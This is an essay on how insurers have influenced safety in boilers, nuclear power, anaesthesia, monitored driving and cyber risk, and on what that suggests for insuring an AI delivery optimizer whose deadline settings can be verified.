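A steam boiler stores a lot of energy, and if rust weakens its shell, it can release that energy all at once. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, and the disaster killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. It sold inspection and insurance together, so if it passed a dangerous boiler that later exploded, it had to pay for the damage.

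An inspector could climb inside a cold boiler, look for cracks and rust, tap the plates with a hammer and check the safety valve. He could also fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure above its working level. Water barely compresses, so a weak shell usually leaks in this test instead of exploding. He could calculate the highest safe pressure from the size, thickness and condition of the shell.

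The boiler pressure limit is the closest historical match for a conservative setting. Higher pressure gets more work out of each ton of coal, so keeping to the limit raised an owner's fuel bill every day. The safety valve worked like a run-time filter, releasing steam whenever the pressure exceeded the limit. Some operators tied the valve down to get more power, much as a dispatch manager might switch off a speed limit at lunchtime.

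Insurers influenced owners mainly through their ability to withdraw cover. *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (McClure, 1968) describes nuclear property policies with a clause of the kind boiler insurers use. If an inspector finds a dangerous machine or vessel and the owner won't take it out of service for repair, the insurer can suspend cover on it immediately by written notice. Cover returns only when the insurer formally agrees. Few owners would run a boiler for long without insurance, so the threat of suspension gave them a much more urgent reason to make the repair than a slightly higher premium next year would.

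The explosion figures suggest a mixed record for the insurers. By a commonly quoted count, North America had 10,000 or more boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910. By the end of that period there were 1,300 to 1,400 a year, four decades after Hartford Steam Boiler began inspecting. Steam power in American factories grew roughly tenfold over the same years, so each boiler may have become safer. The company could inspect only the boilers whose owners chose to buy its insurance, and owners who skimped on maintenance were probably less likely to buy it.

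State law could reach boiler owners who did not buy insurance. In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for building and inspecting boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, which many states adopted. Explosions became rare over the following decades, and the timing suggests that the codes did more to prevent them than voluntary insurance had.

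The two explanations overlap, because insurers helped make the codes work. Hartford Steam Boiler had its own design standards before the states had theirs, and many states still let insurance inspectors do the inspections the law requires. Better steel and welding also made boilers safer, and electric motors let many small factories get rid of their boilers. A fair estimate of the insurers' effect would need explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and pressure.

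Boilers kept improving under pressure limits. Devanney notes in *Underwriter certification of nuclear* that the *Sultana*'s boilers ran at about 10 bar, while modern ones reach nearly 300 bar, are more than three times as efficient and have an excellent safety record. Engineers could raise the limit because they understood why boilers failed and could test new designs. Similarly, a delivery company might be able to justify a shorter deadline on streets where it had good evidence that riders could meet it safely.

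Devanney wants to use the boiler model for nuclear power, and he points to Germany, where inspection bodies compete for customers. He argues that competition keeps them from being too strict or too lax, though he admits they sometimes get the balance wrong. A firm choosing between inspectors may prefer the more lenient one. Hartford Steam Boiler had a stronger reason to be strict, because it insured the boilers it inspected and so paid for its own mistakes.

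### Nuclear: setting a price without accidents

Reactor owners in the 1950s wanted far more liability cover than any single insurer would sell. Insurers formed pools, with 138 companies in one liability pool and 105 in a mutual one, and could then offer $60 million per reactor site. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the liability pools' successor, American Nuclear Insurers, is the only pool that writes nuclear liability cover in the United States.

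The insurers in the nuclear pools didn't want to pay twice for one accident, so nearly all ordinary policies excluded nuclear damage. These exclusions left a much smaller gap in cover than AI exclusions do, because a reactor's own policy covered anyone who might be liable, including the supplier of a faulty valve. The exclusion in ordinary liability policies applied mainly to people who already had that protection. If a delivery company's insurer adds the AI exclusion CG 40 47 to its policy, the company has to find replacement cover itself.

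McClure reports that, for damage to the reactors themselves, insurers first considered covering only nuclear perils and leaving fire to ordinary policies. They put everything in one policy instead because, after an explosion, it might be impossible to tell whether the blast had caused the nuclear damage or the other way round. Marsh objects to AI exclusions for the same reason, arguing that nobody can separate AI's contribution to a loss from the other causes.

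Nuclear insurers had almost no claims to average when they set liability premiums. They began with their own judgment of what a typical power reactor should pay, then scored each reactor against it on type, use, size, location and containment. Containment is the structure that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails, so owners could see that a physical safeguard affected their premium.

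The score set the price of the first $1 million of cover, and each further layer cost a smaller percentage of that price. If the first million cost $50,000 a year, the full $74 million that the pools offered by 1966 cost $339,000, or less than a tenth as much per million. The insurers charged less for the higher layers because they believed that very large accidents were much less likely than small ones.

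The insurers also needed a way to correct a wrong guess, so they put about 70% of each premium into a reserve and promised that after ten years they would refund whatever they had not spent on claims. Claims and expenses in the first eleven years came to about $112,000, so in 1968 the pools returned 99% of the reserve money they had collected in 1958. Even so, McClure wrote that nobody yet knew whether premiums were too high or too low. An accident at one plant would have cut every owner's refund by the same percentage, so the refund, like the mill mutual's, gave an individual owner little reason to be safer than the others.

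### What the premiums implied

*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes how Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner in the early 1970s, inferred the chance of a reactor accident from insurance premiums. For cover between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million. About 42% went on expenses, which left $580 to pay claims. An insurer that collects $580 a year to cover a possible $1 million loss breaks even if the probability of that loss is 0.00058 a year, or about once in 1,700 years of running a reactor.

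Denenberg prepared his estimate for a 1973 licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which in March 1979 had the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. Claims from people outside the plant were settled for $25 million. American reactors had by then run for a combined 500 years or so. Wood compared the premiums with the Reactor Safety Study, the government's official 1975 estimate. The last column uses the same formula for both estimates.

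| Source of the estimate | Chance of a $25 million accident, per reactor per year | Chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 33,000 | 1.5% |
| Insurers' premiums | 1 in 1,060 | 38% |

The insurers, who would lose money if they were wrong, came much closer than the government's engineers. The engineers had tried to list every way a reactor could fail and add up the probabilities, so anything they missed made the total too low. Trout also reports a 1981 comparison in which premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the official figure was once in 20,000. A review of actual events in 1992 again found the insurers' figure more accurate.

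A single accident is weak evidence for any probability. Premiums also include a payment for bearing risk, which should make the implied probability too high, but in Wood's comparison it was still too low by about half. The estimate excludes accidents costing more than $95 million because the insurers refused to cover them. Still, the example shows that insurers can set a usable price for a new danger when engineers can rank plants by how dangerous they are, even if the engineers can't say exactly how dangerous each one is.

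### Whether nuclear insurance made plants safer

ANI also adjusts the price for each plant. Its engineers inspect the site and calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. John Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023) compares premiums with measures of nuclear safety. Trout, citing Gudgel, reports that the rating factor tends to agree with the NRC's inspection reports and with a mostly non-public safety index from the industry's own inspection body. This suggests that ANI's engineers can tell well-run plants from badly run ones.

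Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), concludes from case studies of nuclear power, pollution and healthcare cybersecurity that insurance can improve firms' safety. But in the nuclear case, the premium was small next to what an owner lost when a reactor stopped. A site's liability premium is on the order of $1 million a year, so a 20% discount saves roughly $200,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 in a day, so avoiding one unplanned shutdown is worth far more to the owner than the discount.

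After the Three Mile Island accident, claims from outside the plant came to $25 million, but cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, and its owner had only $300 million of property insurance. In 1980, utilities responded by setting up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that now covers damage to their own plants and the cost of long outages. It insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International (2019).

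NEIL's engineers work with each member to prevent losses. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that NEIL can also demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if its funds run short, though it has never done so. Members therefore have a financial interest in how well the others run their plants. An industry mutual for AI firms could give its members a similar interest in how the others run their AI systems, but that depends on rule changes discussed later.

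The utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, also in response to Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other utilities spend about two weeks at a plant, usually every two years, and watch how people operate and maintain it. INPO grades each plant and shares the results privately among the industry's chief executives. NEIL uses the grades in setting premiums, so a poor grade can raise the owner's insurance bill as well as embarrass it.

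Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, explains why competitors agreed to this. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so a badly run plant in another state threatened their own business. Delivery companies have no such fear, since a serious crash involving one platform's rider may even send customers to its rivals.

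Rees also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO's peer inspectors had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner changed little until it could no longer sell the plant's power. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left.

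American plants did improve. The average reactor produced about 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, and automatic emergency shutdowns dropped from about seven a year per plant to less than one. Insurers, INPO and the NRC all pushed for these improvements, and owners wanted to sell more electricity, so the insurers' share of the credit can't be measured precisely. Owners cooperated because better maintenance made the reactors more productive as well as safer. In delivery work, by contrast, a longer deadline normally means fewer deliveries per rider.

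### The limit on nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 weakened the insurers' influence in another way. Congress wanted utilities to build reactors, but the utilities were unwilling to risk unlimited claims. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress, describes the law as a way to remove that barrier and guarantee money for victims. The law capped an owner's liability at $560 million. Private insurers covered $60 million of that, and the government promised the remaining $500 million for a very small fee.

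The cover is much larger today. Each reactor site buys $500 million of cover from ANI, and if an accident costs more, every participating reactor owner contributes to a second fund of just over $16 billion, according to WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a broker's guide. Under the NRC's slightly earlier figures, each of 95 reactors could owe up to $158 million. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that a reactor would pay no more than $24.7 million a year, and that Congress would have to approve any compensation beyond these two sources.

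Under the second fund, an owner whose carelessness causes an accident pays only a small share of the damage. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to other people. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. The owner at fault pays no more per reactor than the others. Because they share the bill, all owners have a reason to want each other's reactors inspected, which helps explain their support for INPO. Neither the owner nor ANI has any financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap.

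*Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, objects that government protection left a federal agency to set safety standards that insurers could have set. But the insurers of the time might not have taken on that role. McClure thought that most reactors couldn't have operated without the government's promise, because early studies put the worst case at a billion dollars or more and the insurance pools could raise only $60 million. Wood accepts that some limit on liability may be necessary but argues that $560 million was too low, partly because Congress had assumed that insurers were exaggerating the danger.

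A court judgment against a delivery company isn't capped the way liability for a reactor accident is, except that some states limit particular kinds of damages. But if the company is judgment-proof, neither it nor its insurer would pay for the worst cases, just as with a reactor accident above the cap.

### What an inspector could rely on

Insurers handled physical safeguards best. An inspector could see a sprinkler pipe, a boiler plate or a reactor's containment, and the owner couldn't easily remove it afterward. Engineers had also tested these safeguards. FM burned racks of goods to test sprinklers, boiler inspectors pumped shells above their working pressure, and reactor builders did the same to containment buildings with air. An insurer could therefore give credit for a safeguard and expect it to be there and work until the next visit.

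The delivery company's 20-minute deadline is harder to rely on. A manager can change it in seconds, and nobody has tested how many injuries it prevents the way FM has tested sprinklers. A filter with a verified bound is easier to rely on than the deadline because it is a separate component and an engineer can check the proof, but a software update can remove it without leaving any sign a visitor could see.

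Insurers had some experience with safeguards that people could undo, and it was less encouraging. At Peach Bottom, the safeguard was an operator staying awake, which inspections every couple of years could not ensure. A boiler inspector who found a safety valve tied down could suspend the cover, but the operator could untie the valve before an announced visit and retie it afterwards. Similarly, an insurer that visited the delivery company once a year could miss a deadline that dropped to 12 minutes every lunchtime.

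## Learning from anaesthesia, driving and cyber insurance

An insurer that rewarded the delivery company for its 20-minute deadline would be judging how managers behave day to day, because nobody can inspect a deadline the way an engineer inspects a boiler. Insurers have already pushed anaesthetists, motorists and firms exposed to hackers to take more care, with very different results.

### Anaesthesia

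In the early 1980s, anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in American medicine. At the hospitals affiliated with Harvard Medical School, they made up about 3% of the insured doctors but accounted for about 12% of the money paid on claims. The hospitals jointly owned their insurer, the Controlled Risk Insurance Company, so they bore the cost of those claims.

Harvard's anaesthetists studied their worst accidents and found that in many, nobody had noticed in time that the patient was getting too little oxygen. In 1985, Harvard's hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards, which required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and watch breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar national standards in 1986. From 1990 it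 also required pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure the oxygen in the blood.

The society also began a study of closed malpractice claims. Because the cases were over, insurers risked little by letting practising anaesthetists read the files, which held medical records, expert opinions and the amount paid. In *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (1989), Tinker and colleagues reviewed 1,175 of these claims and judged that extra monitoring would have prevented 31.5% of the injuries. Those injuries had cost about 11 times as much as the others.

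The files did not show how many operations had gone well, so nobody could calculate an accident rate from them. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which could bias their judgment of the care. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of the same care with different outcomes. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. An expert reviewing a dispatch setting after a pedestrian's death would probably be biased in the same way.

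Insurers did reward the new practices. The state-created malpractice insurer in Massachusetts reportedly took 20% off the premium of anaesthetists who used pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors. On a typical premium of about $18,500, the discount was worth $3,700 a year, roughly the price of an oximeter. Closer monitoring didn't reduce the number of operations an anaesthetist could do, so there was almost no lost income for the discount to offset.

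The figures for the following years look impressive. The premiums below come from a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article and are adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serious anaesthetic accidents among healthy patients at Harvard's hospitals | 10 in about 757,000 operations (1976 to mid-1985) | 1 in about 244,000 operations (mid-1985 to mid-1988) |
| Share of closed claims involving death or permanent brain damage | More than half (1975) | Less than a third (2000) |
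| Average premium | $32,620 (1985) | $20,572 (mid-2000s) |

### What made anaesthesia safer

Researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement came from the standards. At Harvard, the accident rate fell by about two-thirds, but there were only 11 accidents in total. If the standards had made no difference, a drop at least that large would still have happened by chance about one time in five.

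The national claims also began improving a decade before the standards. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage fell steadily from 1975, and they concluded that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors. Breathing accidents did make up a smaller share of the severe claims after the monitors arrived, which suggests that the monitors helped with the accidents they were designed to catch.

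A Danish trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff detected low oxygen about 19 times as often in the oximeter group, but the two groups had similar complication rates. The trial was far too small to measure an effect on accidents as rare as Harvard's, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

Researchers disagree about how much safer anaesthesia became. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* reported that deaths fell from about 1 in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000. Robert Lagasse's 2002 review, *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?*, put the rate at about 1 in 13,000 and found little evidence of a dramatic fall. The estimates differ partly because the studies count different patients and different deaths.

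Law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver (2005) credit malpractice liability with pushing anaesthetists to act. That is plausible, because high premiums gave every anaesthetist a financial reason to support reform and the insurers' files showed what was going wrong. But bad publicity and the profession's own safety campaign also encouraged reform, and better drugs and training would have made anaesthesia safer anyway. The premium discount probably mattered least, since the ASA had adopted national standards before the discount could have influenced many doctors.

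### Monitored driving

Car insurance provides better evidence that monitoring people changes their behaviour. Insurers traditionally set premiums by a driver's age, address, vehicle and past accidents, which reveal little about how the person drives. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that offered new customers a device to plug into their cars. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking for up to six months. Customers got a discount for signing up, and a good score could lower their later premiums.

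The economists had records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, starting before the programme began. They compared the change in each monitored driver's claims between the monitoring period and afterwards with the change over the same periods among drivers who never signed up. This removes the effect of constant differences between the two groups, such as skill, and of the normal change in a customer's claims over time.

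Drivers were about 30% safer while the device was in the car than after the insurer removed it, so the gain largely disappeared. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, a summary of the research, notes that drivers who had signed up were still less risky afterwards than those who hadn't. Changed behaviour accounted for 64% of the difference in risk between the groups, and the rest arose because safer drivers were more willing to accept monitoring.

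The scores also remained a good guide to each driver's risk after monitoring ended. An insurer would learn much less from claims over the same six months. The average driver in the study made one liability claim every ten years, so the insurer would need around 7,000 drivers in each of two groups to detect a 30% difference between them. The delivery company has the same problem with serious injuries, which happen too rarely to show whether its deadline is safe, but its dispatch log records every deadline, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

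Most drivers declined the offer. Jin and Vasserman estimate that being monitored bothered the average driver as much as losing $93 would. The insurer had to offer large discounts to get people to sign up because, if it raised prices for everyone who refused, those customers could switch to a cheaper rival. Even so, the programme produced a combined net gain for customers and the insurer of $13.30 a year per driver, or 1.7% of the premium.

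A delivery company would also worry about the data reaching an injured person's lawyer. Its insurer would need to record the company's delivery deadlines as well as the riders' speed. If the device measured only speed, the company could keep its 12-minute deadline and leave the riders to pay for their speeding.

### Pricing a machine's driving

Lemonade, which discounts miles driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, can see which software version is installed and use that to predict risk, according to InsideEVs. Lemonade says prices fall as versions improve. An insurer that can see the software version could in principle also charge different prices for conservative and aggressive settings, if the car reported the setting and claims differed enough.

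The discount works because the insurer charges by the mile. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* explains that customers in Arizona, Oregon and Washington pay a monthly base rate plus a few cents for each mile. At 6 cents a mile, someone who drives 1,000 miles pays $60 on top of the base rate. If the car drives half of those miles itself, the mileage charge falls to $45. The customer gets the saving in the same month, without waiting for an accident-free year or a renewal.

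An insurer could charge the delivery company in the same way, with a lower rate for each order that had a 20-minute deadline. Switching to 12 minutes at lunchtime would then cost the company more that day. The insurer would need reliable access to the log and better evidence about accident rates than Tesla's own figures, which Lemonade relies on. Those figures also come from cars with a driver supervising the system.

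### Why cyber insurers couldn't tell which safeguards worked

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Lawsuits followed, and insurers began to cover them. By 2012, the Department of Homeland Security hoped insurers would improve security across the economy. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that insurers were expected to see thousands of claims, learn which safeguards prevented attacks and give discounts to firms that used them. Unlike a government agency, they could also update their requirements every year.

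The plan failed at the first step because insurers lacked good data. Companies had to report stolen personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, and many did, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods when their targets' defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

Insurers relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's security. A firm could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and still have old accounts that needed only a password. Insurers could have run technical tests, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that brokers and clients pressed for quick, unobtrusive assessments, and that insurers who insisted on more could lose business to rivals. Most premiums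 depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security usually paid about the same.

An insurer can make money by pricing policies by revenue, even when it can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, because large firms have larger losses on average. Trout reports that cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. If the delivery company's insurer priced its policy by revenue, the insurer's profits would be no evidence that its customers were becoming safer.

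### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment, rose much faster than insurers had expected. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. By 2020, cyber insurers as a group were paying out about two-thirds of their premiums in claims. Trout blames the pandemic, when staff began working from home on poorly protected connections. That explains the losses of 2020 better than the rise that began in 2019.

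Attackers often got in with stolen passwords. Multi-factor authentication can stop this by requiring a second proof of identity, so many insurers refused to renew a policy, or cut its ransomware cover, unless the company used it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' anxiety with making multi-factor authentication standard. The threat of losing cover probably influenced companies more than a discount would have, because many needed the insurance to satisfy their own customers.

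But insurers can require a safeguard without knowing how well it works. In 2023, the broker Marsh compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Firms that used multi-factor authentication everywhere it mattered were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident, while those that automatically kept their systems in a secure configuration were nearly six times less likely. The comparison doesn't prove cause, since well-run firms tend to do many things well, but it suggests that insurers' best-known requirement was a relatively weak safeguard.

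Insurers also struggled to check that customers met the requirement. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the company's policy. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

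Checking has since improved. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the cloud companies that host them. CSIS, however, writes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed proper means of verification. Both accounts could be right if the scans mostly find weaknesses visible from outside. For example, an insurer would learn nothing about the delivery company's deadlines by scanning its website.

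### How lawyers kept the causes out of the files

After a cyberattack, a company's insurer often provides a lawyer, who hires technical investigators to find out what happened. Because the investigators work for the lawyer, the company has a better chance of keeping their findings out of court, but this arrangement can stop anyone from learning how to prevent the next attack.

A 2020 case shows why lawyers worry. After a breach exposed the data of about 100 million people, the bank Capital One hired a security firm, Mandiant, through its lawyers to investigate. A federal judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. The judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for ordinary business reasons, and the bank had already sent it to about 50 employees and several regulators.

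For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who respond to cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, or not to recommend improvements, and kept findings from the victim's own technical staff. Insurers tended to learn what they did by word of mouth. An insurer could therefore pay thousands of claims without recording which safeguards each victim had in place.

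Anaesthesia's insurers had much better files. The patients' medical charts were written before anyone thought of suing, and the researchers waited until the claims had closed. A delivery company's dispatch log is more like the medical chart, because the software writes it before any accident. The company's investigation after a crash is more like the Mandiant report, and its lawyers may not want it to put in writing that the deadline was too short. Insurers who want to learn how deadlines affect accidents would learn more from old logs than from new investigations.

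### Whether insurers act as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often do a regulator's work, such as collecting accident data and writing safety rules, and sometimes do it better than the government. An insurer that overestimates a risk loses customers and one that underestimates it loses money, while a government agency faces neither loss.

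Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to do this. If an insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price and take the benefit. They also argue that a deductible isn't really a way for insurers to regulate, because it leaves the customer uninsured for part of the loss. Trout answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and specialist insurers seem to do it best.

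The driving study strongly supports Ben-Shahar and Logue, because it measured a large improvement at an ordinary insurer in a competitive market. It also supports part of the objection. The insurer could recover the cost of its discounts because rivals couldn't see its customers' scores. Jin and Vasserman estimate that a rule letting drivers take their data to another insurer would lead the insurer to monitor fewer drivers and leave customers worse off.

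Cyber insurance supports Abraham and Schwarcz on both points, since insurers lacked the information to set premiums according to customers' security and feared losing customers if they tested it. Abraham nonetheless expects AI insurance to grow. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sharkey and Abraham, compares it with cyber insurance, now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. The size of that market doesn't show that insurance prevents losses, because a market can grow that large just by paying for them.

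Trout adds that a liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid paying for it. Research he cites on insurers covering employers against discrimination claims found that their advice concentrated on avoiding lawsuits. Where courts judge carelessness by what others in the industry do, he also expects a dominant insurer to bring the worst firms up to the usual level but do little to raise standards beyond it, because a higher standard would make more of its customers negligent. Anaesthesia is a partial exception. Hospitals that owned their insurer adopted a standard well above normal practice, but the anaesthetists wrote it themselves and it cost them little to follow.

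### The prediction about catastrophes

Trout expects insurance to work best on rare accidents that harm outsiders and cost more than $100 million. Managers tend to neglect such accidents, while an insurer that might have to pay out hundreds of millions has reason to study the danger closely. Industry contacts told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

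The three lines of insurance in this section can't test that prediction, since one anaesthetic accident or car crash costs far less, and most cyber policies limit or exclude catastrophes. Trout's best quantitative evidence is about leaks from underground fuel tanks. In 2011, Yin, Kunreuther and White studied what happened after Michigan ended a state fund that had paid for clean-ups without charging riskier owners more. Owners had to turn to private insurers, who set premiums by a tank's type and age. Leaks fell by more than 20%, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million.

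That is about $130,000 per leak, so the study is weak evidence about accidents costing more than $100 million, although Trout counts it as evidence on catastrophic pollution. It is better evidence that premiums can reduce harm when they reflect something an insurer can check. It also compares private insurance with a fund that charged everyone the same, so the 20% figure doesn't show how tank owners would have behaved without insurance.

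### How an optimizer compares

The table sets out the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Condition | Anaesthesia | Monitored driving | Cyber | Delivery optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of conduct before any loss | Medical chart | Device in the car | Questionnaires, later scans | Dispatch log |
| Insurer learns the cause of a loss | Usually, from closed files | Partly | Often not | If the company shares its log |
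| Cost of taking more care | Small | Mostly inconvenience | Moderate | Lost efficiency on every order |
| Who keeps the gain from fewer claims | The hospitals that own the insurer | The insurer, until the driver leaves | The insurer, until the firm leaves | The insurer, until the company leaves |

An insurer can get better records on a delivery optimizer than on a company's cyber defences, because the optimizer's settings are a few numbers that software records and collisions are hard to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can make most AI safer, but they accept that insurers may be able to build reliable models of crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Their doubts apply much more to other optimizers. When a pricing system overcharges people or a scheduling system wears staff out, there may be no visible event to count, so an insurer would struggle to learn how often it happens.

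The cost of being careful is the bigger obstacle. Anaesthetists and motorists could be more careful without earning much less, so a modest reward was enough to persuade some of them. But a 20-minute deadline costs the company money on every order. The study of monitored drivers suggests that the company might also go back to 12 minutes once the insurer stopped monitoring it, so the insurer would have to keep both the monitoring and the reward permanently.

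When many companies share an optimizer, one fault can affect them all at once, a risk that is smaller in anaesthesia and ordinary driving. If one developer supplies dispatch software to hundreds of delivery companies, a single update that shortens deadlines could raise accidents at all of them in the same week. Cyber insurers face this problem with Windows and the large cloud services, and have responded by limiting how much cover they sell. An insurer might also limit cover for users of a popular dispatch system, even if each customer ran it conservatively.

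An insurer can afford to send an engineer to study a platform that delivers millions of meals a week, but it will probably send only a questionnaire to a company with 50 riders. The large platform may not need the insurer's help, because it has enough deliveries to measure the effect of its own deadlines, and it may keep much of the risk itself. The small company needs the insurer's data far more but is less likely to get it.

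An optimizer that runs a chemical reactor comes much closer to meeting Trout's conditions. A leak could injure hundreds of people outside the plant, and the policy would be large enough to justify a specialist's time. Sensors already record the temperature and pressure, so the insurer could see how close to the limit the optimizer ran the reactor on any day. The owner would still lose output every day by running the reactor cooler.

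## Showing an insurer that an optimizer is bounded

The delivery company's log records every deadline, but not what the company promised, who can change the setting or what the software prevents. The company has to give the underwriter those facts in a file before a 20-minute deadline can lower its premium.

### What goes into the file

| Item | What the delivery company might write | How an underwriter could check it |
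|---|---|---|
| Objective | The system minimizes rider minutes and wages. It gives no weight to danger. | Read the settings that the software loads |
| Setting | Deadlines assume 15 kilometres per hour. Only the operations head and the safety manager, acting together, can change this. | Compare the record of changes with the two names |
| Proved limit | No plan that passes the filter needs a higher average speed or uses a street against its legal direction. | Run a proof checker |
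| Assumptions | The map is less than a week old. The clock starts when the rider has the food. | Follow a sample of trips |
| Test results | The back-test and the six-week trial, including the results that look bad | Repeat part of the back-test |
| Logs | Every deadline, blocked plan and manual override | Choose a random week and read it |
| New versions | Ten days' notice of any change to the software or the limit, with the tests repeated | Match version numbers in the log with the notices |

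A company might prefer not to disclose its optimizer's objective, but an underwriter can learn a lot from it, because the optimizer gives no weight to any harm that the objective leaves out.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a similar package for AI systems that need permission to operate. Each document has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Altering the document changes the code, so an insurer disputing a claim years later can confirm that it has the original file. The AI system must reach a minimum score in each of five areas, so good record-keeping can't make up for weak controls. No insurer appears to use the scheme, but any company could add hashes to its file at almost no cost.

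A hash can't show that the company is running the software it described. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme she directs, that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof applies to the actual system and not to some other one. For a food delivery company, the cheapest check may be for the insurer to place a few dozen orders at busy times and ask the riders what deadline the app gave them.

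### The three parts of a guarantee

The proved limit is the hardest item in the file for an underwriter to interpret. Under the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a guaranteed-safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts.

A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The delivery company's model would include the street map, how long riders wait at restaurants and how fast they travel. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. For example, it might rule out deadlines that require riders to travel faster than 15 kilometres per hour. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, which may be a proof that it always complies or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

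Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. They rank verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. A standard set of tests ranks 2, and a sound limit on the probability of failure ranks 9. They think a verifier needs at least an 8 to give strong guarantees. The delivery company's proof could rank 9 as verification, but its two handwritten traffic rules would rank only 3 out of 7 as a specification, because they cover a narrow part of safety. An underwriter who hears that a system is "formally verified" should therefore ask which safety properties the proof covers.

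Finding a proof can take experts months, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. An underwriter doesn't need to follow the proof and can read the specification and the assumptions instead. Ammann expects human reviewers to focus on these too as AI systems do more of the proving.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. If a driverless car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might later treat the car more aggressively. The paper compares today's testing with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Later bridges failed at a rate below 0.4% per decade, which the paper attributes to better theory, though better steel must also have helped.

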